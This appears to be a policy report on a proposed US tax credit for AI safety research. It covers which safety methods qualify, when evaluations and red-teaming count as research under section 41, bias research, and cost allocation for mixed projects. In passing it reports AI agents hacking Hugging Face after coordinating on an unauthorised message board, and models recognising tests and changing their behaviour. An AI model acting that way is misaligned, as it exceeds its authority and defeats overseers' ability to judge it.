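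Within those limits, the Treasury could publish a revised list each year after advice from NIST and a period for public comment. New entries should apply only to spending after publication, because paying for completed work would not encourage more of it. Before a new method is listed, it could still qualify through the effect test. Removals need more care. If the Treasury dropped interpretability in the second year of a three-year study costing $8 million a year, the example developer would lose $2 million a year that it had relied on when it hired its researchers. Projects that had already started could keep their status for two or three years.

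The Treasury would also need grounds for removing an entry. Methods that have become routine would already be excluded, because they no longer count as research. The Treasury should also remove an entry if customers have begun to pay for the work, or if the evidence shows that the work does not help. The draft entry would produce some of that evidence, because it would require companies to file their comparisons with other methods. If five years of claims showed that interpretability methods almost never outperformed simpler ones, the Treasury could narrow the entry to basic research.

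The people best able to advise on these decisions often work for companies that would claim the credit. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to the 2026 Singapore agenda. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's funding, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. Excluding such people would leave the Treasury with advisers who had never had internal access to the most advanced models. The Treasury could instead let them propose entries and give evidence in public, but allow advisers to vote on an entry only if their employers could not claim under it.

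## Deciding when evaluations and red-teaming are research

Almost any list of safety methods would include evaluations and red-teaming, but much testing is not research. A laboratory that runs the same cyberattack test on every new model is much like a factory inspecting its products. US tax rules have excluded ordinary inspection from the definition of research since 1957.

### What US law excludes

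The current section 41 regulation, in the eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, has three exclusions that affect testing:

- routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control
- routine data collection
- work after commercial production begins, including trial production runs and debugging

The regulation illustrates quality control with a company that wants to paint its blue widgets green. The new paint behaves differently, so the company consults the maker of its spraying machines, who tells it to buy new nozzles. The company then tests the nozzles to check that they work as specified. None of this is research, because the machine maker had already removed the uncertainty and the company compared no alternatives. The example developer's purchased security tools fail to qualify for the same reasons.

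Commercial production begins once a product is ready for commercial sale or use, or meets the company's basic functional and economic requirements. In another example in the regulation, a tyre maker needs a new kind of belt to cool a sticky material. Testing alternative belt designs may qualify, but checking the finished belts for manufacturing faults does not.

For an AI model, the starting date can be hard to determine, because developers use models internally before they sell them. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If internal use makes a model "ready for use", safety tests in the last weeks before its public release may come too late to qualify. The IRS advises its examiners to look for the document in which managers approve a product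 for release. A developer that requires a safety review before that approval has a better argument that the model was not yet ready.

### Testing a design

The section 174 rules on research costs, which supply the first part of the four-part test, make a more useful distinction between quality control and design testing. IRS's *Research or Experimental Expenditures* (1994) defines quality control testing as checking whether particular units of a product conform to specified parameters. Testing whether the product's design is appropriate does not count as quality control. Commentators had asked for this clarification to protect "validation testing", which checks that a design meets its objectives. The clarification remained when the regulation was renumbered in 2014, and Tax Notes reproduces that version.

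IRS's *Research Expenditures* (2014) added an example about a custom-built machine. One component fails a quality control test because its design is wrong. The $8,000 the manufacturer spends on redesigning and retesting the component counts as a research cost, but the $2,000 it then spends on producing the component does not. The example includes no research cost for the original test.

A tax adviser could use the 1994 wording to make an ambitious claim that the quality control exclusion applies to none of a developer's pre-release testing of a new model. The adviser would argue that factories inspect units because units vary, but every copy of a model's weights is identical, so a developer testing a new model is always testing a design.

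An inspector could reply that the 1994 definition applies only to section 174. Section 41 has its own exclusion for "routine or ordinary" testing, which does not mention units. Section 41 also requires a process of experimentation that evaluates alternatives, and running a test with a fixed pass mark does not do this. The developer could not claim the tests as the remaining 20% of a qualifying training project either, because that allowance does not cover excluded activities. The inspector's case seems stronger, but a safety credit should settle the point in the statute.

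The two sections also treat timing differently. Under section 174, a cost can count after production begins if the design is still uncertain. In 2014 the IRS refused to set a fixed cut-off for that section, although section 41 has one. For software, the IRS's *Guidance on Amortization of Specified Research or Experimental Expenditures under Section 174* (2023) is stricter than the general rule because testing counts only until the program is ready for sale or in service. Later work counts only if it produces an upgrade, defined as new functions or a material gain in speed or efficiency. This definition fits safety work poorly because a safety fix often stops a model from doing something. The guidance doesn't change the section 41 rules, but a drafter who borrowed its definition of an upgrade would need to add safety to it.

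### Drug trials and blood tests

The section 41 regulation relaxes the production cut-off for drugs. A company can still claim for clinical testing after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved a drug if the tests are meant to establish a new use, characteristic, indication, combination, dosage or delivery form. Each of these counts as new only if the FDA must approve it. A trial of an approved heart drug as a migraine treatment could count, but another trial of the same dose for the same heart condition generally would not.

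Developers also put existing AI models to new uses. Suppose a developer lets a chatbot already on sale make payments from a user's bank account. This creates new possible harms even though the weights are the same, and testing for them is more like a trial for a new indication than like debugging. A safety credit could include an equivalent rule. The drug rule works because the company does not decide for itself what is new, but AI has no general equivalent of FDA approval, so the statute would have to list the qualifying changes, such as access to new tools, further training, or release to a new group of users such as children.

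The OECD also uses medical examples to distinguish testing from research. Routine blood tests for medical checks are not research, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is, even though the laboratory may analyse both sets of samples in the same way. A routine autopsy is medical care, while a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is research. Keeping daily temperature records does not count as research, but investigating a new way to measure temperature does.

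A doctor who orders a routine blood test does not know what it will show, so an unknown result is not enough to make a test count as research. The drug programme counts because its results answer a question about the drug itself, and the temperature project counts because it may improve the method of measurement.

### A dividing question

Both sets of rules suggest that, for a safety credit, an evaluation or red-teaming exercise should count as research if its result settles an open question about the design or the method, but not if it only shows whether a product meets a known standard.

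A team can determine whether a test is research before running it by writing down what it will do with each possible result. If the team will use the result only to decide whether to release the model, the test is quality control. It is research if the team will use the result to choose which of two safeguards to build, or to find out whether the test measures what the team thinks it measures. An inspector can later compare this record with what the team did.

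A company could abuse this by inventing a second safeguard that it never intended to use, so the inspector should ask for evidence that the second safeguard was a real candidate, such as working code or a design that engineers had costed.

### What evaluators do

Devising a new test usually qualifies as research, because AI models become too capable for existing tests. METR estimates how long a software task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Developers have the same problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's models had outgrown most of the company's tests of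 autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge what its model could do.

How to measure such models is an open question of method. Under section 41, the developer can name the new test as a process it uses in its business. Adding 200 questions to an old test in the same format would probably not qualify as research.

Running an established test before release usually doesn't count as research under the dividing question, however much skill it takes. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. Computing costs vary widely. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) prices a 500-task security test at 82 cents for a small model on a rented chip and $1,658 for Claude Code, Anthropic's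 coding agent, when it can start helper agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, at about $9,500.

Part of that process can still be research. Before its main runs, METR tries the model on a small set of tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Choosing an existing scaffold is probably no more experimental than choosing a vendor's product. Designing a new one because the existing ones don't bring out the model's full abilities could qualify as research. So could investigating whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as increasingly likely.

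Whether open-ended red-teaming counts as research depends on how the team works. Replaying a library of known attacks only checks a system against an existing standard. A team is testing a filter's design if it suspects the filter fails on requests split across several messages, tries different ways of splitting them and records which ones work. Less structured attacks may uncover worse flaws, but they are harder to claim for. A log of each attack, the reason for trying it and the result may be enough to show systematic trial and error.

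Monitoring a released model is routine data collection, apart from any work on a new monitoring method.

Incident investigations contain both kinds of work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after coordinating on a message board that nobody had authorised. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine whether specific training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

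Working out which models took part, and when, is fact-finding. Testing rival explanations of why training produced the behaviour is closer to the OECD's example of investigating cancer deaths. If the model is already in commercial use, the debugging exclusion could still block the claim. The IRS guide offers some help, since under it the exclusion covers "debugging" but not "correction of flaws", and the taxpayer's labels are not decisive. A developer would be safer running the causal study as part of the design of its next model.

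### The $10 million line

The example developer spends $3 million on devising new tests, $5 million on running established tests before release and $2 million on repeating them afterwards. The table compares the dividing question with the adviser's argument that every pre-release test examines a design. It assumes that the new tests address real gaps in method and that the repeated tests involve no new use of the model.

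| Spending | Qualifies if the adviser is right | Qualifies under the dividing question |
|---|---|---|
| Devising tests | $3 million | $3 million |
| Established tests before release | $5 million | None |
| Repeated checks after release | None | None |
| Total | $8 million | $3 million |
| Credit at 25%, ignoring the base year | $2 million | $750,000 |

A failed test can change how much spending qualifies. Suppose a pre-release test shows that the model will help a user attack a power grid, and the developer spends $400,000 of the $5 million redesigning the safeguard and retesting it. That $400,000 would qualify, as the redesigned machine component did, and would add $100,000 to the credit. The developer would need to record this cost separately, starting on the day the test failed.

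### The case for paying for routine tests

Excluding most of the $5 million may seem at odds with the purpose of a credit meant to reduce harm. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests to decide whether to release a model. An unnoticed dangerous ability can hurt people who never bought the product, so a developer that pays the full cost of testing has too little reason to test thoroughly.

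Repeated runs are the easiest part of an evaluation to cut. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times. A single run without failures is similarly weak evidence that a model is safe. But running a comparison of nine models on nine tests eight times instead of once would raise its cost from about $40,000 to $320,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen, even though the price of a given level of performance has dropped dramatically.

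Paying only for new tests could also discourage developers from using shared ones. A company would get 25 cents on the dollar for writing its own test and nothing for running one that its competitors also use. Regulators and customers could end up with private tests whose results they cannot compare.

Routine testing, however, produces little of the shared knowledge that justifies a research subsidy, and developers would do much of it anyway to avoid releasing a defective product. Checks on a released model tend to grow with the number of users, so a credit for them would pay the most to the company with the most customers, whether or not it learned anything.

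A percentage credit also rewards expensive testing. Hugging Face reports that on one web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 to run and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. A 25% credit would pay $394 towards the first and $43 towards the second. Fixed payments would avoid this, but they would be difficult to set when the same 500 tasks can cost 82 cents or $1,658.

### A lower rate for established tests

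Congress could create a separate category for established pre-release tests, with a credit rate of perhaps 10%. The example developer would receive $500,000 for the $5 million it spends on these tests, in addition to the $750,000 for devising tests. The total of $1.25 million would be half of what it would get if the whole $10 million line counted as research.

The lower rate would also reduce the incentive to relabel routine testing as research. With no separate category, relabelling $1 million of testing gains the developer $250,000. If that testing already earns a 10% credit, the gain is $150,000.

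The category would need a cap on spending per model, because otherwise a developer could run thousands of unnecessary tests partly at public expense. It should cover only tests on a published list and require enough repeated runs to make the results reliable. Tests that the law already requires and payments to outside testers need their own rules. The category should exclude checks after release unless a listed change, such as access to new tools, creates a new use to test.

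Support for established tests would be a subsidy for prevention, so Congress should put it in a separate provision with its own expiry date. If Congress instead broadened the definition of "research" to cover these tests, developers could use the same definition to claim the full rate for ordinary product testing.

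## Deciding whether bias and societal-impact research counts

Published lists of safety research disagree most about work on bias and on AI's wider effects on society. Some of this work is also ineligible under section 41, which excludes research in the social sciences, arts and humanities, however rigorous it is.

### The social-science exclusion

The section 41 regulation in the eCFR counts economics, business management and the behavioural sciences as social sciences, which are excluded from the credit. In its example, an insurance company developing a new life insurance product studies how price and tax treatment affect demand, how much interest rates may vary and how long customers are likely to live. None of this research qualifies. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to the law before a 1986 tax reform, excludes everything outside laboratory science, engineering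 and technology, and gives a new cookbook as one example.

Bakhshi and Puttick (2022), in *A note on international comparisons of R&D Tax Credit programmes*, interviewed officials in four countries about exclusions of this kind. They report that the US credit originally left out the social sciences to prioritize science and technology, and still does because technical research is easier to measure and administer. They add that no business had raised the exclusion as an issue. AI developers that employ economists and psychologists might do so.

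The OECD's definition of research includes the social sciences, since it covers "knowledge of humankind, culture and society". It does not count the routine use of established methods. A regular labour survey that tracks long-term unemployment is not research, but data collection for a study of one region can count if the study uses original interview techniques. Similarly, a developer that sends its customers a standard questionnaire about job cuts is not doing research, but one that devises a new way to separate the effects of AI from those of a recession might be.

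The UK draws on the OECD's definition but leaves out the arts, humanities and social sciences. The guidelines in *CIRD81910*, part of the manual published by the British tax authority, HMRC, state that work in these fields is not science for tax purposes. Research to devise new scientific or technological survey and sampling methods can still count if it forms part of a qualifying project. *CIRD81300*, also in the manual, adds that eligibility depends on the work and not on a person's job title. In its example, a film studio builds software to preview costumes on digital actors. People with artistic training can count when they help solve the technical problems, but not when they design clothes purely for their look. A sociologist who helps engineers build a fairness test could therefore count, but a colleague who studies unemployment could not.

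Canada also excludes the social sciences, with a narrow exception for psychology. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED Glossary* (2026), a company can claim psychological research that directly supports a technical project and is no larger than the project needs. In the agency's example, engineers adjust a machine, with a person at the controls, until that person can use it without excessive effort. Under the same rule, an AI developer could claim a study of how people in distress interpret a chatbot's replies if its engineers needed the results to redesign those replies.

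### What passes the US test

Technical methods for reducing discriminatory outputs have the best claim to qualify. Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applications, and finds that changing only the applicant's name changes the ranking. Its engineers could remove names before the model reads the application, retrain the model on different data, or penalise the difference during training. They do not know which method will remove the difference without making the rankings less accurate, so they test all three. This work passes the four-part test for the same reasons as the filter for dangerous requests.

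Only some work on measuring unequal performance qualifies. Inventing a way to detect whether a speech model misunderstands some accents more than others can qualify, because the test is a new technical method. Running the finished test on each new release is quality control, which does not qualify. Asking customers from different regions how satisfied they are is market research, which the regulation excludes separately.

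Studies of effects on jobs, elections or users' wellbeing generally do not qualify, because they belong to economics, political science and psychology, even when they use a large randomised trial. The developer also cannot claim them under a technical project's 20% allowance for other work. Mental health is the least certain case. Canada's tax agency removed psychiatry from its list of social sciences in 2015, and a US developer that studied whether chatbots worsen psychosis could argue that this was medical research. The developer would still have to connect the study to a new or improved product.

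| Work | US section 41 | UK | Canada | OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method of reducing discriminatory outputs | Yes | Yes, if it advances the field | Yes, if it seeks a technological advance | Yes, if new to the industry |
| New technical test of unequal performance | Yes | Yes, on the same condition or as part of a qualifying project | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if new to the industry |
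| Routine use of an existing test | No | No | No | No |
| Study of jobs, elections or wellbeing | No | No | Only psychology that supports a technical project | Yes, if the study is original |

### The case for including it

Work that qualifies as research must also qualify as safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation most clearly supports including bias research in the credit. Haykel calls the organisation's approach to qualifying research "expansive". ETO's definition of safety also covers fairness, although ETO took no position on a subsidy.

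One argument for counting this research is that people are already suffering the harms it studies. In the United States, an algorithm for allocating extra medical care underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of illness. In *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, Brown (2026) reports that civil rights advocates warn new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI. The advocates were defending state regulation, not asking for a tax credit, but their concern supports treating discrimination as a safety problem.

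The methods also overlap. Researchers have used bias as a test case for adjusting a model's internal values, and a technique that removes one unwanted association may help remove another. If the credit covered using such a technique to reduce deception but not discrimination, companies would describe their projects as work on deception.

A narrow list would also favour the school of thought that concentrates on severe or large-scale risks. Leaving out bias was reasonable for Open Philanthropy, a funder with limited money, and for Delaney and colleagues, who were studying a particular field. A tax law that copied their lists would turn their priorities into public policy, although many people who work on AI harms do not share them.

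The economic case for including the social studies is stronger than the US exclusion suggests. Bakhshi and Puttick argue that the UK risks missing out on innovation by excluding these fields. Australian officials told them that unfinished research using tax data suggested social-science research benefits other companies about as much as research in other fields does. Austria and Norway, which subsidise this research, had no evidence either way.

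### The case for leaving it out

Companies already have reasons to reduce bias. Federal law prohibits discrimination in hiring and lending, and a bank is unlikely to buy a model that could get it sued. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that the White House budget office told vendors seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias in their models. A credit for the same measurements would cover part of the cost of winning those contracts.

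This argument is weaker where nobody pays for the result or enforces the law. An applicant wrongly rejected by a model is not the developer's customer and may never learn what happened. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports on a presidential order against state AI laws, of which California has enacted the most. If the order weakens state rules on discrimination, companies will have less legal reason to do the research, and the case for a subsidy will be stronger.

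In Ren and colleagues' results, ordinary progress in models appears to reduce bias on one version of a test and increase it on another, so a drafter cannot assume that better models will solve the problem of bias.

A drafter might also worry that bias and social research would take money meant for more severe risks, particularly if Congress capped the total cost of the credit. Foreign evidence is mildly reassuring. Fifteen countries told the OECD in 2020 that their research tax incentives covered the social sciences and humanities. In Austria, one of the 15, these fields account for 2% to 5% of applications and less than 1% of the relief that companies seek, according to Bakhshi and Puttick. But Austria's incentive is open to research of every kind, so it draws technical claims from the whole economy. A credit limited to AI safety would draw far fewer technical claims, so social research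 could make up a larger share.

### Two wordings of fairness

Political opposition probably depends more on how the law describes bias research than on whether the law includes it. The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation titles its entry on discriminatory outcomes "Bias and Fairness", while Haykel's explainer titles its entry on comparable benefits for all users "Fairness". In the public safety framework that each claimant must maintain, the memo requires "bias mitigation strategies", while the explainer requires strategies for the fair treatment of users. Haykel gives no reason for either change.

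The explainer's wording is broader in one respect, because it covers ordinary product improvements such as fluency in more languages. If a developer spent $20 million on such improvements and the work passed the research test, a 25% credit would be worth $5 million, four times what the example developer could claim on its entire $5 million bias budget. A dominant-purpose rule would exclude most of this work, because developers do it mainly to win customers.

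The explainer is narrower in another respect, because it covers only users. When an employer uses a model to screen applications, the user is the employer, not the rejected applicant. Likewise, a patient is not the user when a hospital uses an algorithm to allocate care. The memo's phrase "discriminatory outcomes" covers both the applicant and the patient, so it is the better starting point for a law about harm.

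### Federal policy on bias in 2026

Any credit enacted now would have to get past an administration that uses the word "bias" differently. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), notes that the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it aims to keep out of models the government buys.

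The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two standards for language models. "Truth-seeking" means accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means the model is a nonpartisan tool. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that companies could lose contracts if their models appear to break these rules. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidance has been in force since March 2026 and is due to expire in December 2027. The Department of Energy (2026) included it in a letter on procurement policy in May.

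These rules apply to government purchases. They do not stop companies from studying discrimination or Congress from subsidising that research. But the president would have to sign the bill, and opponents could easily attack an entry called "Bias and Fairness". The rest of the credit may be better received. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A voluntary tax incentive is consistent with that preference.

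The larger danger is that, after enactment, the meaning of "bias" could change with each administration if the Treasury and the agencies it consults define it. Under the same statute, one Treasury might allow the credit for research on racial discrimination in lending and the next only for research on political slant, so a company could not count on the credit when planning a three-year project.

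Congress could describe the technical problem without using the word "bias". An entry might cover "new methods of detecting or reducing differences in an AI system's decisions or error rates that result from a personal characteristic irrelevant to the task, whether or not the people affected use the system". Engineers can test for such differences by changing one detail of the input, such as the name on a loan application or the political party that a user mentions, and keeping the rest the same. The entry would therefore cover both kinds of bias. Inspectors would still have to judge relevance in some cases. Age, for example, should not affect a credit limit in the way it affects the dose of a medicine.

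### The $5 million line

The example developer spends $3 million on technical work to develop methods of reducing discriminatory outputs and new tests for finding them. It spends the other $2 million on studies of how its products affect employment, elections and users' wellbeing. If the law treated none of this as safety research, the developer would get no credit for it. The table shows the other options, assuming all the technical work passes the four-part test and ignoring the base year.

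| Option | Qualifying expenditure | Credit at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Include everything | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Include technical work, plus social studies up to 20% of its cost | $3.6 million | $900,000 |
| Include technical work only | $3 million | $750,000 |
| Include technical work and fund social studies by grant | $3 million | $750,000, plus any grant |

Fully including bias and societal-impact research would require Congress to lift the social-science exclusion for this credit. IRS examiners would then have to judge whether a study of elections was original, which is further from their expertise than judging software. A cap would limit the cost of their mistakes, but they would still have to make the same judgements, even with less money at stake.

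Limiting the credit to technical work would be the simplest choice, and Congress could improve it by borrowing Canada's exception. Suppose $400,000 of the social spending pays for psychological research that engineers need to redesign the chatbot's replies to users in distress. Counting it would add $100,000 to the credit, and an inspector could check the claim against the engineers' plans.

Grants suit the remaining social studies better than a tax credit would. A developer that pays for research on how its own product affects elections can choose a harmless question, or drop the project when the early results look bad. A grant agency can have specialists select the proposals and give the money to researchers outside the company, although those researchers would often need the company's data. The $500,000 that full inclusion would pay towards the developer's $2 million of studies could instead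 cover the whole cost of a smaller independent study. If the developer received a grant, it could not also claim the credit for the same work, because section 41 already excludes research that someone else has funded.

Grants are more exposed to politics because an administration that disliked the subject could stop awarding them without changing the law. Even so, the best arrangement is probably to give the credit to technical work under the neutral wording, add the Canadian exception, and fund the other studies with grants.

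## Dividing the cost of mixed projects

Once a drafter has decided which activities count as safety research, an accountant still has to work out what they cost when the same engineers also do capabilities research. The example developer's largest line, the $30 million training project, is a mixed project of this kind. Its engineers are training a new version of the company's commercial model. Suppose that all of the work passes the research test, and that:

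- 60% of the research activity, measured by cost, is safety work
- one part, a $9 million tool for detecting when the model deceives its users, is entirely safety work and has its own staff and budget
- a purely commercial version of the project would have cost $24 million, because the developer would have kept some safeguards anyway

Safety work therefore costs $18 million. Half of that is spent on the detector, and the other half is mixed into the remaining $21 million of the project's spending.

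US tax law has no rule for separating safety work from capabilities work, so Congress would have to adapt the wording of rules written for other purposes. The 80% rule separates experiments from other research work. The shrinking-back rule applies the research test to smaller parts of a product. The rule for software with two functions separates a company's internal use from use by outsiders. A proportional split and an incremental rule have somewhat closer precedents in the treatment of wages and factory supplies.

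### The 80% rule and shrinking back

Once a project meets section 41's 80% threshold for experimentation, the company can count all of the research on it. In an example in the eCFR, a carmaker lowers the hood of an existing model to save fuel and has to redesign the air intake and cooling to match. Designing and testing alternatives takes up 85% of the work. The other 15% involves no alternatives, but it also counts if it is research and no exclusion applies.

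A safety credit could treat a project as safety research if 80% of the activity was safety work. At 60%, the training project fails.

The company then shrinks back, applying the test to the most significant part of the product and then to smaller parts, until one passes or there is nothing left to divide. In the regulation's example, a new carburettor may pass even if the motorcycle engine as a whole fails. The detector is the equivalent here. The $9 million spent on it qualifies, for a credit of $2.25 million at 25%, but the $9 million of safety work elsewhere in the project earns no credit.

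The developer would have a reason to define the detector broadly. If safety work is spread evenly through the other $21 million, the developer could add $4.8 million of that spending to the detector and still have a part that was 80% safety. The claim would rise to about $13.8 million. The regulation refers to elements of a product, which should rule out arbitrary portions, but AI training divides less obviously into parts than an engine does. The safety credit should require the developer to name the parts in its project plan before work starts.

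### The two-function software rule

Under the software rule, a company first counts the full cost of any part that serves only outsiders. It can then count 25% of the remaining cost if outsiders account for at least 10% of the use of the rest. In the eCFR's example, a company spends $50,000 on a program. Half of that pays for a part that only outsiders use, and the company expects outsiders to use 15% of the other half's processing time. It counts all $25,000 of the first half and 25% of the second, or $6,250.

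If "safety" replaces "use by outsiders", the developer counts the $9 million detector and 25% of the remaining $21 million, which is $5.25 million. The total is $14.25 million, and the credit is about $3.56 million. The remainder meets the 10% minimum because about 43% of it is safety work.

A flat 25% is easy to apply but usually wrong. Here it allows $5.25 million for $9 million of safety work. If only 10% of the remainder were safety work, it would allow the same amount for $2.1 million of safety work. Raising the minimum safety share from 10% to 25% would prevent the overpayment, but projects with a share above 25% would still get too little.

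### A proportional split

The simplest method is to multiply a project's total cost by the share of its activity that qualifies. For the training project, that is 60% of $30 million, or $18 million, and the credit is $4.5 million.

Section 41 already works this way for most wages. As the U.S. Tax Court (2026) explains in *George*, wages generally count to the extent that the company pays them for qualifying work. The regulation also requires companies to apportion costs when employees do research partly in the United States and partly abroad. Under an exception in the regulation, all of an employee's wages can count once 80% of the employee's work qualifies. A safety credit should leave out that exception because it would bring back the 80% threshold for each employee.

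A proportional split requires someone to label each hour as safety or capability work, but some hours serve both purposes. An engineer might spend a week training the model to indicate when its answers are uncertain, which makes it both safer and more useful. Safety and capability often improve together, so such cases will be common. Suppose they make up a third of the project's safety activity, or $6 million. The developer's qualifying expenditure would be $18 million if all of this work counted and $12 million if none did, which changes the credit by $1.5 million. The statute could reduce disputes by making joint work a separate category and fixing the share that counts. At one half, the developer would have $15 million of qualifying expenditure.

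### Counting only the extra cost

Under an incremental rule, the qualifying expenditure is the project's cost minus what a purely commercial version would have cost. The training project cost $30 million and the commercial version would have cost $24 million, so $6 million qualifies and the credit is $1.5 million.

This is much less than the $18 million of safety work because the developer would have done $12 million of that work without a credit. At least $3 million of the $12 million is for the detector, perhaps a simpler one, because the project costs only $21 million without the detector, while the commercial version, made up of the same work, costs $24 million. Only the incremental rule excludes this $3 million from the credit.

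The nearest US precedent is *Union Carbide v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Korman, 2012), a federal appeals court ruling on a chemical company that tested new methods in working plants and sold what it made. In one project, the company ran a new catalyst 19 times. It claimed a credit for all the raw materials, including those it would have bought for ordinary production. The court allowed a credit only for the additional supplies, because a credit for the rest would be an unintended windfall. The ruling did not deal with wages, which are likely to be a larger cost than supplies for a safety team.

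The precedent is also under challenge. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello et al., 2026) reports that a case brought by J.G. Boswell, a cotton and tomato grower, went to trial in November 2025 and was still awaiting a decision in June 2026. The IRS wants to limit claims for process research to the costs above those of normal production, while the company argues that the law covers all supplies used in the research.

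The *Brief of the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Chemistry Council* (2026) supports the company, pointing out that the statute covers "any amount" paid for supplies used in qualified research. It adds that the *Union Carbide* court deferred to the IRS's reading of an unclear regulation, and that the Supreme Court has since cut back such deference. Even in 2012, one of the three judges thought Congress might well have intended the broader credit. If Congress wants an incremental rule for safety research, it should write one into the statute and apply it to every type of cost.

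Nobody built the commercial version, so the developer has to estimate what it would have cost. Lowering that estimate by $1 million adds $250,000 to the credit. A budget that managers approved before anyone proposed the extra safety work would be good evidence of the cost. The cost of the previous release would be weaker evidence, since training costs change quickly.

| Method | Qualifying expenditure | Credit at 25%, ignoring the base year |
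|---|---|---|
| 80% rule with shrinking back | $9 million | $2.25 million |
| Two-function rule | $14.25 million | $3.56 million |
| Proportional split | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Incremental rule | $6 million | $1.5 million |

### A jump at the threshold

The 80% rule becomes generous as soon as a project reaches the threshold. Suppose the training project's safety share is 79%, and the detector is still the only part that passes separately. The developer then adds or relabels $300,000 of safety work within the same budget, which raises the share to 80%:

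| Safety share | Credit under the 80% rule with shrinking back | Credit under a proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | $2.25 million | $5.925 million |
| 80% | $7.5 million | $6 million |

The $300,000 increases the credit by $5.25 million under the 80% rule and by $75,000 under the proportional split.

The developer could also reach the threshold without doing more safety work or relabelling commercial work as safety work. If safety work made up 79% of the project, the developer could move $375,000 of commercial work into another project. The remaining $29.6 million would then be 80% safety work, and the credit would be $7.4 million. Even at the original 60%, moving $7.5 million of commercial work elsewhere would leave a $22.5 million project that qualified in full, and the credit would be $5.6 million. An inspector could object that the work belongs together, but would have to prove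 it from plans that the developer wrote.

### Proving the share in court

*Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023) is the leading case on the 80% fraction. In it, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a shipbuilding claim. Under Judge Brennan's opinion, the denominator is the research activity on the component, leaving out ordinary construction work, anything that section 41 excludes, and anything that does not count as a research cost. The numerator is the portion of that activity that belongs to a process of experimentation.

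The company tried to prove its share by showing how much of each ship was new. One of its technicians estimated that 87% of the production time on a tanker barge went into features that differed from those of an earlier tanker. The court rejected this measure because the rule applies to activities, not to the parts of a ship. An AI developer would have the same problem if it called a project 80% safety work because 80% of the new features in a release were safeguards. One difficult capability might have taken most of the engineers' time.

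Estimates of staff time also failed. A witness called 60% a reasonable figure for the lead engineer, but the engineer also handled payroll, clients and bids, and no record showed how much time went into experiments. The company also had not divided its $609,276 of design and management wages among the 11 ships.

Some parts of the vessels might have qualified on their own. A side plate on a dry dock, for example, went through five designs. But the company had claimed for entire vessels and had no separate records for the parts, so the court could not shrink the claim back to them. Brennan advises companies to document research on smaller components if they may not be able to prove the claim for the whole.

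The ruling did help claimants on one point. Brennan accepted that building a prototype can be part of a process of experimentation if the company uses the prototype to compare alternatives systematically. The Tax Court had held that it never could. Brennan also saw no reason why an expensive prototype should make a project less likely to pass. By the same reasoning, if a developer trains a trial model to compare two safeguards, the training could count as safety activity along with the tests.

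The same appeals court ruled similarly on records in 2024 in *Scott Moore v. CIR*, upholding a finding that the evidence did not show how much of the disputed work qualified, if any.

The U.S. Tax Court was more flexible in *George*, where it rejected the IRS's argument that *Little Sandy Coal* required records of staff hours. Grant Thornton's *Tax Court memo reinforces importance of high-quality documentation* contrasts this flexibility with the more mathematical approach of other recent cases.

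*George* would be less help to a mixed project. In the poultry trial where the IRS raised the argument, the court did not need a precise fraction because it found that everything the staff did was part of the experiment. A developer whose safety share is close to 80% would need to establish that share precisely. The poultry company also asked the court to shrink back wherever a trial failed to qualify, but the court refused because the company offered no basis for doing so.

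Under a proportional rule, a company with weak records may still receive some credit, because courts can sometimes estimate the amount of a claim once the company has proved that some qualifying research took place. A developer that claimed a 60% safety share but proved only 50% would lose $750,000 of its credit on the training project. Under the 80% rule, a developer that could prove only 79% would lose $5.25 million.

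### Records a research team could keep

Most of a research team's cost is pay, so time records are the most direct evidence. Each engineer could divide the week among a few codes, such as safety, capabilities, joint work and administration, with a separate code for any part that might qualify by itself. More codes would give more detail but make people less willing to fill them in accurately. In *George*, the consultants claimed no wages because the credit was not worth the effort of allocating them.

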